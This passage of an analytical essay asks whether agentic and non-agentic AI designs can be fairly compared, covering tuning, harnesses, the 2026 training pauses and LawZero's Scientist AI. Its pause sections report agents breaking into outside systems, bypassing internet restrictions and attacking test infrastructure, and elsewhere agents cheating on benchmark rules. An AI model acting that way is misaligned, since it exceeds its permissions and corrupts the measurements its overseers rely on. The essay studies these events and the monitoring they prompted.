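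They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly improved the result, and went through the settings again until nothing helped. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW needs to match a rival's result, divided by the amount the rival used. The best alternatives did as follows:

| Model size, parameters | Speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | Up to 1.4 times |
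| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | About 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |

Many of the earlier claims relied on a weak baseline. Several teams had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most inventors claimed for a new optimizer. The team behind Soap, one of the alternatives, had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

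Giving both designs identical settings can also make the comparison unfair. For example, weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, works best at about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Similarly, a prompt written for an agent may work poorly for a single model call, so using it for both could put the single call at a disadvantage.

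*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the speed advantage shrinks as models grow. Qiu and colleagues thoroughly tuned AdamW and three alternatives on a model of 190 million parameters, then used mathematical rules to adjust the settings for larger models. The alternatives stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the larger models used the small model's settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared.

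Wen and colleagues also predicted their settings for the largest models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so their alternatives may have been less well tuned at that size. Both teams worked hard to be fair, yet they still disagree about whether most of the speed-up remains in larger models. It is hard to say who is right, partly because they used different data and batch sizes.

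The same difficulty would be much worse when comparing agents with non-agents at the scale of the leading laboratories, because nobody can repeat a billion-dollar training run fifty times with different settings. Researchers would have to predict good settings from small runs, and they would know more about how to do this for whichever design they had already trained at scale.

### One model, two harnesses

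For agents, much of the effort goes into the harness rather than into numerical settings. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, lists large gaps between developers' published scores on SWE-bench Verified and the scores of the same models on the benchmark's public leaderboard:

| Model | Developer's harness, % | Public leaderboard, % |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | 62.4 | 26 |
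| Devstral Small 2, from Mistral AI | 68.0 | 56.4 |

One likely reason is that the public harness lacked an editing tool called apply_patch, which OpenAI had apparently used in training gpt-oss-120b. In public logs, the model tried to use this tool 860 times. Mavrin prompted the smaller gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. He then built a harness with those tools and the model's own message format. In this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4 per cent, against OpenAI's published 60.7 per cent, and it also matched the published score at a lower reasoning setting.

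This is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce the published scores with the right harness, but weaker evidence of how much the harness raised them, because Mavrin didn't run gpt-oss-20b in the public harness or gpt-oss-120b in his own. At the higher reasoning setting, he also restarted runs that had exceeded the model's context window, so 60.4 per cent slightly overstates the single-attempt score.

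Still, the 36-point gap between two agents running gpt-oss-120b is larger than the 22-point gap between the Agentless pipeline and OpenAI's tool scaffold for o3-mini. An apparent benefit of agency could easily come from one team knowing which tools the model was trained to use.

Building harnesses is slow, and mistakes in them can be hard to see. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that preparing a single benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software for the job. Some scaffolds failed without warning, which made the agent look worse than it was. Leaked data in another scaffold, for airline customer service, made the results invalid, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

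A single model call involves much less software than an agent, so less can go wrong. A hurried comparison is therefore likely to underrate the agent. When a company compares its own carefully built agent with a pipeline that somebody set up in an afternoon, the bias favors the agent instead.

### What equal effort could mean

A comparison that gives both designs the same number of working hours would mostly measure the head start of the established one, because researchers make more progress per hour when they already have good tools. Someone who builds a coding agent today can start from free scaffolds, published records of agents at work, and LLMs that companies have trained for the task, while someone who builds a Scientist AI has to write much of the software first. The established design may also suit the available chips better, an advantage known as the hardware lottery.

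Researchers also can't remove the effects of past work. They could ban existing agent software from the comparison, but everyone would still know which ideas had worked. Dodge and colleagues admit that there is often no way to measure how far past experience has narrowed the search for good settings. Researchers could instead give the neglected design extra hours until it catches up, but that requires estimating how much work the other design has had, and nobody kept such records.

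Skill and motivation are hard to equalise too. People who invented a design know it well and want it to win. If each side's supporters tune their own design, both are motivated, but the more popular design can probably recruit better engineers. A neutral team avoids this imbalance, but its choices may suit neither design. Lucic and colleagues, for example, gave nearly all the GANs they compared the same network architecture, which none of the inventors had designed for.

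Counting trials is more precise than counting hours, but it favours designs with few settings. A single model call has a prompt and a handful of numbers to choose, while an agent also needs tools, a turn limit, a way to shorten its history and a rule for stopping. With the same number of trials, a researcher tests a much smaller share of the agent's possible configurations. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect with 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and a newer optimizer, Muon. Trying one candidate at random gave an expected performance loss, relative to the best candidate, of 7.5 per cent for AdamW and 13.7 per cent for Muon. With ten candidates, both losses were below 1 per cent.

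Lucic and colleagues think the advantage for simple designs is fair, because anyone who uses a complicated method has to find settings for it. That makes sense for a small company choosing a system for next month, but less sense for a government deciding what to fund for ten years, since a difficulty that takes a few million dollars to overcome would hardly matter at that scale.

Another option is to tune each design until more work no longer helps, without trying to equalize the effort. Melis and colleagues did this with an automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. Each design then gets as much work as it needs, even if one needs more. But this works only when researchers can list the settings in advance. Scores can't show whether a scaffold has stopped improving because the design has reached its limit or because nobody has had the next good idea.

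Publishing the whole history of scores against hours worked would help. If the agent leads by 10 points after 500 hours but has stopped improving, while the non-agentic system still gains a point every 20 hours, the lead is weak evidence of which would be better after another 500. This history wouldn't remove the head start, but it would show whether the gap was closing.

### AI research agents as equal labour

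AI agents that do machine learning research could solve some of these problems. A researcher could assign identical copies of one agent to each design, with the same instructions, computing power and time. The copies would have the same skill and no career that depended on the result. The researcher could also repeat the comparison twenty times, with the copies starting from scratch each time, to see how much the winner depended on luck.

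As of October 2026, no published study seems to have given an agentic and a non-agentic design the same research effort. Several recent benchmarks use parts of the method. *FML-bench* (2026) runs six research strategies on the same LLM and gives each one 100 steps per task. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), an agent rewrites a training program, and the original and rewritten versions each get twelve hours of training on the same hardware. This equalizes the computing but not the research effort, since only the rewritten version has had new work.

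Tuning by AI can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents improved other agents, raising the average score from 0.261 to 0.649 on LiveMath, one of five benchmarks, and from 0.578 to 0.998 on ALFWorld. A fair test would have to give the same tuning to a pipeline or a single call. This might not cost much, because on those two benchmarks the coding agents found the same solutions about as often with a budget of $5 as with $25. However, many copies of one agent may all miss the same better solution.

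AI agents with equal budgets may not put in equal effort. In *RSIGym* (2026), six research agents each had $2,500 to spend over five runs. One spent $162 and another spent $2,084. Using the same agent for both designs would reduce such differences, but the agent could still stop work sooner on a design it judged unpromising.

The way agents do research may also favour one design. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) finds that AIDE, a widely used research agent, spends too little effort on tuning. Explicit advice about tuning raised its scores on seven of nine tasks. Without that advice, a comparison run by AIDE would penalise whichever design was more sensitive to its settings. Ordinary tuning software may tune better than agents do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that edited training code came close to classical tuning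 methods but didn't match them.

Research agents are more useful for changes that a tuner can't make. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares a free agent with the same agent limited to tuning, each using eight graphics chips for twelve hours. On one task, Mars-Bench, tuning alone achieved about a tenth of the free agent's gain, because the free agent had replaced the main network. This freedom makes it harder to compare designs, because an agent asked to improve a fixed pipeline might well add a loop in which the model reads test failures and decides what to do next, which would turn the pipeline into an agent. The rules would have to forbid this, and somebody would have to check the code.

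Anyone comparing the designs would also have to check for cheating. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites another benchmark on which agents in one family of configurations exploited the rules of a task, instead of doing it, at rates of up to 47.9 per cent. If one design's score is easier to inflate, equal effort could produce more cheating for that design, so the final test needs data that the research agents never see.

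The hardest bias to remove probably comes from the agents' own training. The public text they learned from contains a great deal about building LLM agents and very little about building something like a Scientist AI, and their developers have also trained them to work as agents. Identical copies would therefore have the same general skill but know more about building LLM agents than about building a Scientist AI. An experimenter could give them a detailed manual for the neglected design, but someone would first have to do the research needed to write it.

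## Laboratories that made different bets, and the training pauses of 2026

When economists can't run the experiment they want, they sometimes look for a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control changes investment for reasons unrelated to the projects' merit. They then compare the projects the event affected with the ones it didn't. The US navy's choice of a reactor for its submarines is a well-known candidate from another industry.

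Two episodes within AI might allow a comparison of agentic and non-agentic systems. Between 2016 and 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind each funded agents and predictors at the same time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of the training that produces agents.

### What a natural experiment needs

Suppose forty agent projects have similar budgets. A fire in a data centre cuts the budgets of twenty of them to a tenth, and a year later those twenty score 5 points less on average than the rest. The fire was unrelated to merit, so both groups should have had the same average merit, and the 5-point gap is the effect of a tenfold budget cut, which is b in the earlier model, P = m + b · log10(I). Design A led design N by 20 points with a hundred times the investment. If spending has the same return for non-agents as for agents, 10 of those points would come from spending and 10 from merit.

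In symbols, let z be 1 for a project that the fire hit and 0 for any other, and write x for log10(I):

Cov(z, P) = Cov(z, m) + b · Cov(z, x)

If z is unrelated to merit, Cov(z, m) is zero and b is the ratio of the other two covariances. With two groups, that ratio is the difference in average score divided by the difference in average x, or −5 / −1 = 5.

The method depends on that value being zero. If a funder had made the cuts instead and chosen projects with 3 points less merit, the gap would be 8 points. An analyst would then set b to 8 and estimate A's lead in merit at 4 points instead of 10.

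The comparison also requires that both groups of projects would have changed by the same amount without the fire, and that their scores are on the same scale. Both conditions are easy to meet for forty coding agents but hard to meet for a chess program and a translation program.

Spillovers hide part of the effect. If the other twenty projects relied on tools that the damaged projects were building, those twenty might lose 2 points themselves. The gap would then shrink to 3 points, and A's apparent lead in merit would rise to 14.

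The comparison also requires enough cases, because scores drift for unrelated reasons. If a project's score typically drifts by 4 points in a year, the difference between one damaged project and one undamaged project typically drifts by 5.7 points, which is more than the effect. With twenty projects in each group, the difference between the group averages typically drifts by only about 1.3 points.

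### The bets of 2016 to 2020

OpenAI began largely as a laboratory for agents. In *OpenAI technical goals* (2016), its leaders proposed to build a household robot, an agent that understood language, and a single agent that could play many games. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and web tasks. An agent in Universe saw the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. By 2018 OpenAI had dropped Universe in favour of Retro, a simpler collection of old console games.

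OpenAI's most expensive agent of the period was OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself over ten months, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Meanwhile, a small group at OpenAI was training networks to predict the next word of a text, and these became the GPT series. OpenAI's publications report the computing used for each in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

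| System | Year | Kind | Training compute, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | Predictor | About 1 |
| OpenAI Five | 2018–2019 | Agent | About 770 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Predictor | Tens |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Predictor | About 3,640 |

The figure for Five comes from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), and those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Five also needed ordinary processors to run its games, about 128,000 cores at one stage. OpenAI didn't publish salaries or budgets by project, so outsiders can compare only the computing part of the investment.

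DeepMind was better known for agents. Its AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, which takes no actions and predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold's median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of a blind test for protein structure prediction, and two of AlphaFold's creators later shared a Nobel Prize.

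The predictor, AlphaFold, also took less computing to train than the agent, AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes twelve agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors. According to DeepMind's announcement of the 2020 AlphaFold result, AlphaFold trained on about 16 of these processors for a few weeks. If "a few" means three and both accounts count processors in the same way, AlphaStar's final training used about fifty times as much computing. Neither figure includes the failed attempts before the final run.

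### Why the laboratories changed their priorities

Both laboratories moved their money for reasons related to results. Their agents had succeeded at their games, and there was little left to win. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017 after it beat the world's top-ranked player, and announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the team would turn to problems in science. OpenAI retired Five from competition after it beat the champions.

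*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that prediction error fell smoothly as computing, data and model size increased. This gave OpenAI a reason to spend more on language models, because it could forecast the benefit. GPT-3 followed within months.

Another reason, according to people who worked on the agents, is that some necessary components were missing. Andrej Karpathy worked on computer-using agents at OpenAI in the Universe period. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the early focus on games was a misstep and that his own project had come far too early. The agents got rewards too rarely to learn much, and their networks didn't yet have a useful representation of the world. He thinks people had to build the language model first. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave a similar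 explanation for the closure of the company's robotics team, which VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). He still believed in the approach but thought some components were missing and that fields with more data offered faster progress.

These recollections come from people explaining why their projects ended, so they may make the ending look more sensible than it seemed at the time. But they agree on the cause, which is directly relevant to merit.

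### Overtaken, or missing a part

OpenAI's agents lost their lead to its language models despite having more funding. OpenAI Five had roughly 800 times the computing of the first GPT, a talented team and a lot of publicity. Yet it could play only one game, using 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters, while GPT-2 could produce passable text on almost any subject. When a design wins on a smaller budget, that is good evidence of its merit, as Dodge and colleagues pointed out about tuning. The early GPT models come close to such a win, because their results persuaded OpenAI to change direction while the models were still cheap.

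The comparison is close but still imperfect, because OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2, which GPT-2 couldn't do. By the time predictors were clearly more useful, GPT-3 had received almost five times as much computing as Five, so the extra computing may explain the later and more impressive part of the predictors' lead.

Later events also make it hard to conclude that agents lacked merit. In 2022, OpenAI used PPO, the RL algorithm behind Five, to tune versions of GPT-3 on human ratings. In January 2025 it released Computer-Using Agent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Universe was meant to train agents to do this, but the new agent combined RL with GPT-4o, which had already learned to handle text and images.

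A calculation shows why the predictor could matter so much. Suppose a web task takes ten correct steps in a row and gives a reward only at the end. An untrained agent that gets each step right one time in ten will succeed once in ten billion attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward. If pretraining raises its chance at each step to 80 per cent, it will succeed about once in nine attempts, which gives RL rewards to learn from. The same investment in the same RL method therefore achieves far more with the pretrained agent.

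An earlier example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human players from recorded games. With imitation alone, it played better than 84 per cent of ranked players. RL then took it above 99.8 per cent of them. Comparing the two stages would not be a fair test of the two designs, because the second stage started with everything the first had learned.

It therefore seems more convincing to me that the early agents lacked a component than that agency itself was the weakness, though this explanation has an awkward consequence for people who favour agents.

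 The missing component came from spending on prediction, so part of the later success of agents belongs to the rival design's budget.

The episode fails all four conditions for a natural experiment. Both laboratories moved money after seeing results. Dota 2 ratings, protein accuracy and text prediction have no common scale. The two kinds of work also influenced each other, since the predictors later served as the base for agents and the agents' training method was used to tune the predictors. Finally, there were only two laboratories with a handful of projects each, and their researchers read each other's papers and sometimes changed employer. The episode can show that a large budget doesn't guarantee success, but not how much a given budget improves performance.

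### What stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 look more like the fire, because they began on known dates and affected one kind of training. The first came after OpenAI's agents, during a July test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are the closed-off environments in which agents run code.

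OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It gives no start or end date, but if the two weeks began with the shutdown, they ended in early August. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI stressed that the summer pause did not halt all research.

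The second OpenAI pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It covered training, evaluation and inference with tools for the company's most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The public learned of this only on 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had also barred internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

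Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments (sets of tasks with a rule for rewarding success) for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by that date, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

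In November Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from that month to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks.

| Laboratory | What stopped | How long | State at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, in the summer | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Over, with some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September |
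| OpenAI | Tool use by its most capable models, in training, evaluation and inference | 20 September to 1 October | Over |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, in the summer | Mostly over by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Still in force in early December |

### A before-and-after comparison

A researcher might hope to use the RL pauses like this. For each laboratory, take the gap between its models' scores on agentic tests and their scores when they answer once without tools. Measure the gap before and after the pause, and do the same for laboratories that didn't pause:

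estimated effect = change in the gap at paused laboratories − change in the gap elsewhere

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Subtracting each laboratory's earlier gap removes any advantage that stays constant, and subtracting the change elsewhere removes progress that all the laboratories share. If the gap grew by 1 point at the paused laboratories and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be −2 points, and the researcher would conclude that agents had made less progress than they otherwise would have because their training stopped.

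That conclusion requires the two groups to have been following the same trend before the pause, and they weren't. OpenAI attributes its summer pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its new model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies also blamed their RL environments for part of the trouble. Companies therefore stopped training when their agents had recently become much more capable. If growth then returned to its usual rate, the pause would appear to have slowed it, and the researcher would overestimate the effect of investment.

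Comparing laboratories only after the pause would tend to produce the opposite error. The companies that paused probably had the most capable agents, so they could still be ahead afterwards, which would make it seem that a pause does not set a company back.

Either error is worse because the pauses were short. Two weeks are about 4 per cent of a year, so stopping all spending for that long lowers x, the logarithm of the year's investment, by only 0.017. The formula for b divides by this number, so if the paused laboratories had half a point more merit than the others, the estimate of b would be too low by 0.5 / 0.017, or about 29, compared with a true value of around 5 or 10 in the earlier examples.

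Even 4 per cent is too high, because the companies didn't stop spending. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. During an earlier slowdown, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It restored those environments only after repairing them. Better tasks probably produce better agents, so some of the apparent cut in agentic training was investment in it.

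The repairs may also have changed what benchmark scores measure, because a model that stops cheating can score lower on a poorly secured benchmark without being less capable. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

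OpenAI's new monitoring would interest an economist more than the pauses because, unlike a two-week pause, it continues to reduce the computing available for agentic training. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing that it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. On a fixed budget, this leaves about a sixth less computing for the agents' own work. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring because its agents had become capable enough to be dangerous, so this reduction, like the pauses, is related to how capable the agents are.

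No extra money went to laboratories with rival designs, such as LawZero, either. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. During the pretraining delay, it moved dozens more engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, with over 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). At best, a pause could show what agents lose when their training stops for a while, but not what non-agents would gain from the same resources.

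### The delay that no incident caused

Anthropic's pretraining delay seems to be closer to a change unrelated to merit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before it trained its next generation of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues more broadly that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Expected capability was therefore still part of the reason for the delay.

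The delay also doesn't help compare agents with non-agents, because it held back pretraining, which both designs depend on. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time.

Outsiders can't check the dates. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody will see the day pretraining starts. The essay finds some support for the delay in the company's stock-market filing of 26 October, which had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place. For a statistical comparison, though, a researcher would need to know how much computing stood idle and for how long.

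Release dates are a poor guide to whether a model was trained before or after the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, just after its RL pause, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the model had almost certainly finished training some time before. OpenAI released Astra in the same week, and part of Astra's training had stopped during the summer. Sorting models by release date would put both in the "after" group, although much or all of their training took place before the pauses.

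### How large an effect would have to be

Suppose that none of these problems existed, and that a pause stopped all progress until it ended. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it puts recent progress at the frontier at about 15 points a year, and its update of September 2026 gives 14. The loss from a complete stop is then

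points lost = points per year × days stopped / 365

| Length of the stop | Loss at 14 points a year | Loss at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Two weeks | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Six weeks | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| 90 days | 3.45 | 3.70 |

A two-week stop therefore means losing 0.5 to 0.6 points of progress. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's table and 142.7 in a later one. The model was the same, so revising the index alone moved its score by 0.4 points, nearly as much as two weeks of progress at the frontier.

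New models also scatter around the trend, because some releases are better than others. Suppose the typical scatter is 2 points, a figure that does not come from Epoch. A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. With one model released after one pause, and a trend known exactly, the standard error is 2 points, so the effect would have to be 5.6 points, or more than four and a half months of lost progress.

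Averaging over many pauses would help, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Detecting a loss of 0.56 points would take

n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.56)² = 100

independent two-week pauses. Six-week pauses would need about eleven. These numbers are for a single score, while the question about agency concerns the difference between two scores, agentic and single-answer. If their errors are independent, the difference has twice the variance, and the study needs twice as many pauses. Only two companies paused, and neither stopped all its progress.

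An effect this small can still matter to a company. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose first place by dropping 1.6 points, and the index would not show that a pause caused the drop.

Longer and more regular interruptions may come. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier laboratory. Such a law would apply regardless of how well a company's agents were doing, unlike the pauses of 2026. But if it took effect everywhere on the same day, no unaffected laboratories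 would be left for comparison. Starting it at different times in different laboratories, in an order set by lottery, would solve that problem. It still wouldn't separate agentic from non-agentic designs, because the wait would delay research on both agents and the predictors inside them.

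## LawZero: paying for the neglected design

The pauses of 2026 held back agents but gave no one more money to build an alternative. The best-known alternative is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop. Donors and governments fund LawZero largely because they worry about agents. They have not seen Scientist AI outperform an agent, so LawZero's budget depends less on the design's merit than an investor's bet would.

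### How the Scientist AI should work

An ordinary LLM learns to produce sentences like those in its training data, whether or not they are true. LawZero wants to attach a source to nearly everything in the data before training. If a web page states that some compound lowers blood pressure, software would record that the author wrote this on a given date, which is true even if the author was wrong. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts. LawZero (2026) describes this as teaching the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

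The system has two trained parts. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. The Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. For the blood-pressure page, it must propose that the compound works, and it might also propose that the author sells the compound. The Predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training corrects the Predictor when these probabilities fit the data badly or contradict each other. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether the compound works, even if no record states this as a fact.

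In use, the Predictor can answer at once or average over explanations. Say it gives a 0.7 probability that the author is careful, and thinks the claim is true with probability 0.9 if so and 0.5 if not. The average is

0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.78

The direct answer ought to be 0.78 too. If it is 0.70, at least one of the four estimates is wrong.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This matters because some forecasts can cause the events they predict. A prediction that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank, so a system rewarded for correct forecasts could learn to issue alarming ones. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of records, and news of the bank's collapse could only enter as an ordinary record in a later training run. The Predictor may still estimate the effects of announcing a forecast.

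Separate software handles searches, tools and other actions. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm an answer or action would cause and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says the system will first be used to guard other companies' AI in this way. An agent with such a guardrail is still an agentic system, so its scores wouldn't measure how well a non-agent performs alone.

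### What the July 2026 paper proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's main theoretical paper. It examines how likely this training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that underestimates harm and so lets it past the guardrail.

People first choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal Bayesian answer, the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous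 Predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

Within each band the dangerous share is at most C · R, so the average over all bands is also at most C · R. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

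The argument therefore depends on C and R, and Bengio and colleagues admit that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If each error had an independent chance of one in 100, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are often related, though, and a single tendency to underrate slow psychological harm could produce most of the 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar in the paper's appendix, where they note that R could be much larger if dangerous errors hardly affect the loss.

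They argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They suggest training many Predictors and checking for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The safety argument also requires that nobody chose the data to steer the system and that the ideal Bayesian answer is itself safe behind the guardrail. Since the theorem measures harm by that ideal answer, it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial queries or agents built on top of the Predictor.

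The paper contains no experiments or performance results. Its argument for accuracy depends on the assumption that the Predictor approaches the ideal answer given enough computing, which would make confident errors rare. It doesn't estimate how much computing is enough. Even for the software that separates claims from facts, the paper only lists requirements.

Bengio and colleagues do make one claim about equal investment. They argue that a Predictor with the same architecture, data and computing as an LLM keeps the information needed to predict text as the LLM does, provided it is close to its target. They call this an engineering requirement that they haven't verified, and the claim leaves open whether the same computing would get the Predictor that close. LawZero goes further in its announcement, concluding that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is reasonable within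 the theory, because dangerous dishonesty is also inaccurate. But it doesn't follow that a Scientist AI would match an agent on the same budget.

Averaging over explanations also takes compute. With 20 sets of three hidden statements, the Predictor would make 80 estimates for one answer, because each set needs one estimate per statement and one for the conclusion. A compute-matched test would have to let the competing system use as much compute.

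### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. Patients who take a drug may recover more often because it works, or because doctors give it to healthier patients, and the same records can fit both explanations. A trial that assigns the drug at random would distinguish them. The usual reply is that the Predictor can read about trials that people have run, and can use other clues such as the order of events. That works for questions someone has already tested. For a new question, the Predictor has to wait for people to run the experiment, while a rival laboratory's agent might run it overnight. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that the data will eventually reveal as much about causes as all observable facts could.

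Another objection is that, outside science and mathematics, the training data rarely confirm that a claim is true. The Predictor might therefore interpret "X is true" as "most people would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many measurements, reports and contradictions at once, so training should favour the factual interpretation. They label this an assumption and propose tests, such as checking that paraphrasing doesn't change the answers. But where nearly everyone shares a mistake, both interpretations predict much the same records, so it's hard to see how training would favour the factual one.

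Critics also point out that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an agent. The guardrail should catch some of these answers, but the theorem doesn't cover misuse or an agent that somebody builds by following such a plan. A related worry is that the network might have beliefs that its outputs don't express. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved this problem.

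LawZero plans to use a Scientist AI both to do research and to guard other AI systems. The objection about causes matters most for performance because it implies that a Scientist AI would do worse at research than an equally funded agent, though only an experiment can show how much worse.

### Results up to December 2026

As of December 2026, LawZero seems to have published no performance results for a Scientist AI. Its research page lists one experiment, which tested whether existing models of 8 to 32 billion parameters detect when researchers disturb their internal signals. Be Giant reported in November that the first working products should appear in 2027.

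The closest evidence comes from outside LawZero. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven ordinary models already have the consistency that LawZero's training aims for. Each model read records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and gave a direct probability for a claim. In separate calls, it gave the probabilities needed to calculate the same probability through a hidden cause, as in the blood-pressure example. In that example, the gap between 0.70 and 0.78 is 0.42 in log-odds.

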